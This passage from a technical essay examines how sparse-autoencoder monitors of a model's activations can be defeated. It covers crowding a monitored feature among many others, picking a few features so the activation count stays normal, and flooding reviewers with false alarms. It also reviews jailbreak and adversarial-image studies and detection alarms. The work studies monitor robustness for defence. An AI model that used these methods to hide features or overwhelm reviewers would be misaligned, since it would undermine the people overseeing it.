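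Replacing a word with a synonym changed about 30% of the set of most active latents but never switched a chosen latent on or off. The latents chosen for switching off were the most active ones, so this fits the finding of Huang and colleagues that paraphrases mostly displace latents near the TopK cut-off. A latent that is stable under ordinary rewording can still fail when someone searches for a change that defeats it.

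The experiment does not show why the readings fell. The new token might have added interference, pushed the latent out of the TopK code, or weakened the feature itself. Li, Srinivas and colleagues did not measure how many features were active, and that number may not have changed.

They also read the latents only at the last token, after a short added phrase that prompts the model to summarise the text. A monitor that takes the largest reading over a whole text is harder to defeat. Suppose the feature is active at ten positions and the monitor has a 76% chance of missing it at each one. If the misses are independent, the monitor has only a 6% chance of missing all ten. But the misses may not be independent. If the same other features stay active from one token to the next, the interference stays almost the same, and if it hides the feature at one token it will probably do so throughout.

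The closest thing to a dense-input experiment uses images. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on four stages of ResNet18, a small image classifier, and compared how many latents were active on normal images and on images altered slightly to fool a classifier. They used a weaker and a stronger attack, with 100,000 images for each condition.

| Layer | Normal images | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
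| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

In the last stage, the stronger attack almost tripled L0. So changes that a person would hardly see can make an activation much denser as measured by an SAE, but the true number of active features may have grown far less. In the running example, L0 would also rise by a factor of 2.8 if the number of active features went from 100 to about 145, because most of the additional latents would be false alarms. Images also give an adversary finer control than text, because pixel values, unlike tokens, can change by tiny amounts.

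Gorton and Lewis see the increase as a sign that attacks exploit interference. They did not check whether any particular feature became harder to detect, so the experiment supports only the claim that an attacker can produce dense activations.

### Whether the model can still use the feature

Hiding a feature from the monitor achieves little if the model can no longer use that feature either. The model's neurons, like SAE latents, take dot products with activation vectors, so they are subject to the same kind of interference.

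Image classifiers show this clearly because their last step is a one-step reader. It takes the dot product of the final activation with one direction per class and picks the class with the highest score. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers with a narrow layer just before this step, so that the class directions had to overlap. They studied small changes to images that made the classifier choose the wrong class.

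One alteration that changed a classification from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between the class directions. Stevinson and colleagues measured the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on all classes except the original and the target. With ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 in two dimensions and 0.16 in ten dimensions. With 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 in 20 dimensions to 0.34 in 100.

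The effect also appeared without a deliberately narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, cut the number of dimensions a classifier actually used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. In a separate toy model where each class had its own dimension, all 1,000 attacks failed.

These results make interference a credible cause of adversarial vulnerability, although Stevinson and colleagues present it as sufficient but not necessary. The results count partly against an adversary's ability to hide a feature, because interference can mislead the model as well as the monitor. They provide little evidence about density, because the experiments varied how many classes shared the available dimensions, not how many features were active on one input. None of the experiments included a monitor. The narrowest layer also reduced accuracy on normal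 images from 89% to 59%, so that classifier was a poor substitute for a model in use.

Making a model more robust could cause it to stop storing some features, which a monitor then could not detect. Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs. These networks had less superposition than normally trained ones, and in the networks they compared most closely, the average interference between features was about half as large. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that such networks can also drop more features than normal ones when each feature is absent from 78 to 90% of inputs. But this difference disappeared when features were absent from at least 98% of inputs, and in the running example, with 100 features active, they are absent from more than 99.8%.

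The model has some advantages over a monitor, which usually reads one layer. The model can use the feature at other layers, where different features may be active, and it can combine several positions. If the feature appears at four positions, each with a different set of 400 other features active, averaging the four readings halves the standard deviation of the interference from 0.31 to 0.16. The chance of missing the feature then falls from 5.5% to 0.07%. A monitor would gain just as much if it averaged over the right positions, but not if it read each position separately.

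The gap can be larger when the monitor reads a different model from the main one, as the Rakuten monitor does. An adversary would then need to activate many features at once only in the model that the monitor reads. If the main model's activations were four times as wide as that model's and the same 400 features were active in both, a one-step reader in the main model would miss the feature only 0.07% of the time.

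Later layers might also remove interference step by step, as an iterative decoder does. Vompa cites a 2025 proof by Liu and colleagues that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can implement iterative sparse decoding. A language model could therefore use features packed too densely for a one-step SAE encoder to read. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them, and Vompa leaves open how much language models use this ability.

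Some direct evidence suggests that a latent can stop activating while the information remains. Li, Srinivas and colleagues trained linear probes to detect broad properties of their texts, such as whether a prompt was harmful or a review was positive. They applied each probe to 600 altered texts. The share of cases the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and it did not rise in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The models' summaries of the altered texts rarely mentioned the new token.

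This comparison favours the probes, because the alterations targeted the latents and many different features can indicate a broad property such as harmfulness. It also counts against crowding as the explanation. A probe's output is computed in one step from the same vector, so hundreds of extra features should have disturbed the probes too, unless the probes' directions barely overlapped with those of the features. The alterations more likely exploited weaknesses of individual latents.

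An engineer could prevent the model from using information the monitor cannot read by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, so that later layers receive nothing else. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) made this replacement at one layer in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*. If the encoder drops a feature, the later layers lose it too, except for any part that other latents carry. A monitor with a threshold above zero could still miss a weak latent that the model uses.

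Saiyed and colleagues were not testing a monitor. They wanted to know whether the SAE would protect a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Across six models, the median success rate of one automated attack fell from 55% to 19%, and that of another from 19% to 10%. They then took attack texts made for the unmodified model and tried them on the model with the SAE, using SAEs with different values of L0 on Gemma 2 9B:

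| L0 of the SAE | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 21.2% |

L0 here is a property of the SAE, not of the text, so this doesn't show that dense inputs are more dangerous. An SAE with an L0 of 11 discards most of what an activation contains, including whatever made the attack work. On Llama 3.1 8B, success rose only from 0.5% to 2.3% as the budget grew from 32 to 256 latents, or from one successful prompt to five out of about 218 for each setting.

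### Whether the crowd would go unnoticed

If the encoder has a fixed threshold and does not scale its inputs, 400 random extra features are easy to notice because L0 jumps to almost 4,000. An adversary who can pick nine ideal features is much harder to detect this way. The nine features raise L0 only from about 145 to 180, which is within its normal range of about 90 to 235 when between 80 and 120 features are active.

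The increase in L0 also depends on the layer. In Gorton and Lewis's image experiment, the weaker attack increased L0 by 28% at the first convolution but by less than 2% in the last stage. The stronger attack increased it only slightly at the first convolution but hugely in the last stage. An alarm on a single layer could easily miss one of these attacks.

A TopK encoder's L0 is fixed, so it doesn't show how many features are present, but an engineer can count the pre-activations above a fixed threshold before the TopK selection. A large activation vector norm is another clue, though a single strong feature or a long context can also increase it.

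In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested latent counts as a warning sign in language models, and left out TopK and BatchTopK SAEs for this reason. They trained a small model on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then gave it stories with typos. When every word had a typo, almost 30% more latents fired than on the clean version. That figure includes every latent that fires anywhere in a text, so it can rise even if no single token activates more latents than before.

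Their jailbreak experiment is more relevant because it counts latents on one token, the last of the prompt. Of 9,938 jailbreak prompts from an existing collection, 4,571 succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B. These had a higher L0 than the failed ones, but the difference was too small for a reliable alarm. A detector that used only the number of additional active latents classified 67.8% of the prompts correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its task was also unusual, because it had to distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones rather than from normal prompts.

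Suresh and colleagues suggest that the extra features camouflage the request and distract the model from refusing it. This resembles hiding a feature among many others, except that the model fails to refuse, rather than a monitor failing to detect the feature. A higher count of active features also doesn't show that the extra features caused the jailbreaks to succeed. When they fine-tuned the model to make its latents on successful jailbreaks resemble those on failed ones, the success rate fell from 46% to 7%. However, the latents on failed jailbreaks presumably include some related to refusing, and training the model to activate those would reduce jailbreaks whether or not the extra features played any part.

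Reconstruction error could also serve as a warning, because it should rise when more features are active than a TopK encoder can keep. But a low error doesn't prove that the code is right, because basis pursuit can return a wrong code that fits perfectly. In language models, a few very strong components can also dominate the activation, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that reconstructing the dominant one accurately can hide a large error in everything else.

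Total error can reveal little about how a reconstruction affects the model. In Vompa's results on Qwen3-4B, the one-step TopK SAE explained 99.89% of the variance and the matching-pursuit SAE explained 99.90%, yet substituting the TopK reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss more than twice as much as substituting the matching-pursuit one. An alarm on total error could also miss the disappearance of one monitored feature.

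Suresh and colleagues combined both signals in what they call an energy score:

$$F = \frac{\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \ln \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training data and $p_i$ is the firing frequency of latent $i$. The second term gives more weight to rare latents. A latent that fires on 0.1% of training examples has a weight of 6.9, and one that fires on 20% has a weight of 1.4. The score therefore responds more to many rare features than to the same number of common ones.

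The score's accuracy, measured as the chance that a text with typos scores higher than a clean one, was 0.815 when 20% of the words had typos and 0.999 when 80% did. A standard measure of how far an activation lies from the training data, which needs no SAE, reached 0.762 and 0.982. The score detects unfamiliar text, but typos differ from dense inputs, and the gain over the simpler measure was modest.

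An alarm can also depend on which latents are active instead of how many, so it works with TopK. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this for image classifiers. They trained TopK SAEs on several layers and stored the average code for each class. For a new image, they computed the cosine similarity between its code and the average code of the predicted class, then averaged this over the layers. They treated a low average similarity as a sign that the image was unfamiliar.

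The method averaged 0.924 over eight sets of unfamiliar images with one classifier and 0.896 with another, on the same scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. The best of seven existing methods scored 0.894 and 0.893. Performance varied widely, and the score with the first classifier was only 0.726 on the hardest set. Using earlier layers as well as the last one improved the results on every dataset.

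If the added features displaced half of 100 equally strong latents, the similarity between the new code and the old one would fall to 0.5, which such an alarm should detect. If they displaced only nine, it would fall to 0.91. Karmacharya and colleagues did not vary density, and their method needs a predicted class for comparison, which ordinary text does not have.

There is weak evidence that the approach could work for language models. Saiyed and colleagues compared the most active latents on attack texts made for different models. The overlap between two attack texts, measured as the number of shared latents divided by the number active on either, averaged 0.36, compared with 0.09 for random text. An alarm could look for this shared pattern. An alarm could also work without an SAE. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains an ordinary autoencoder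 only on the internal representations of safe inputs and treats a high reconstruction error as a sign of attack.

An adversary who knows about such an alarm would try to evade both the alarm and the monitor. Suresh et al. and Karmacharya et al. tested typos, jailbreak prompts and unfamiliar images that were not designed to evade both, so their detection rates are probably higher than they would be against such an adversary.

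### Floods of false alarms

Crowding can also do harm by triggering the monitor too often. This is easier for an adversary than hiding a feature, because the monitored feature does not have to be present, the model does not have to read anything, and the attack does not have to go unnoticed. The adversary needs only a supply of harmless texts that produce dense activations.

A monitor calibrated to raise a false alarm on 0.1% of vectors when 100 features are active raises one on about 6% when 400 are active. If the monitor uses the largest reading in a text and the interference varies independently from token to token, a harmless 50-token text triggers it 5% of the time at the usual 100 active features and 95% of the time at 400.

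Relatively few such texts could overwhelm the people who review alarms. If a service handles a million messages a day and the monitor flags 0.1% of them, reviewers see 1,000 alarms a day. Adding about 1,000 dense messages would double their work.

The engineer might respond by raising the threshold until dense inputs cause no more false alarms than ordinary ones used to. But the monitor would then miss the feature about 41% of the time even at the usual density of 100. At that point, the adversary could stop sending dense texts and send the monitored feature in ordinary ones.

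This kind of attack works mainly against fixed thresholds on unscaled inputs, because with TopK encoders or scaled inputs, having more features active at once mostly causes missed detections.

An alarm for unusual inputs has a similar weakness, because many harmless texts are unusual. In the small story model of Suresh and colleagues, the average energy score was 528 for normal stories, 569 for stories with typos in half the words, and 600 for Shakespeare. Blocking every high-scoring text would therefore block some literature before badly typed stories. It is better to send these texts to a slower check, such as an iterative decoder or a second language model. This can leave the monitor's threshold unchanged, but an adversary could still use up computing time by triggering many extra checks.
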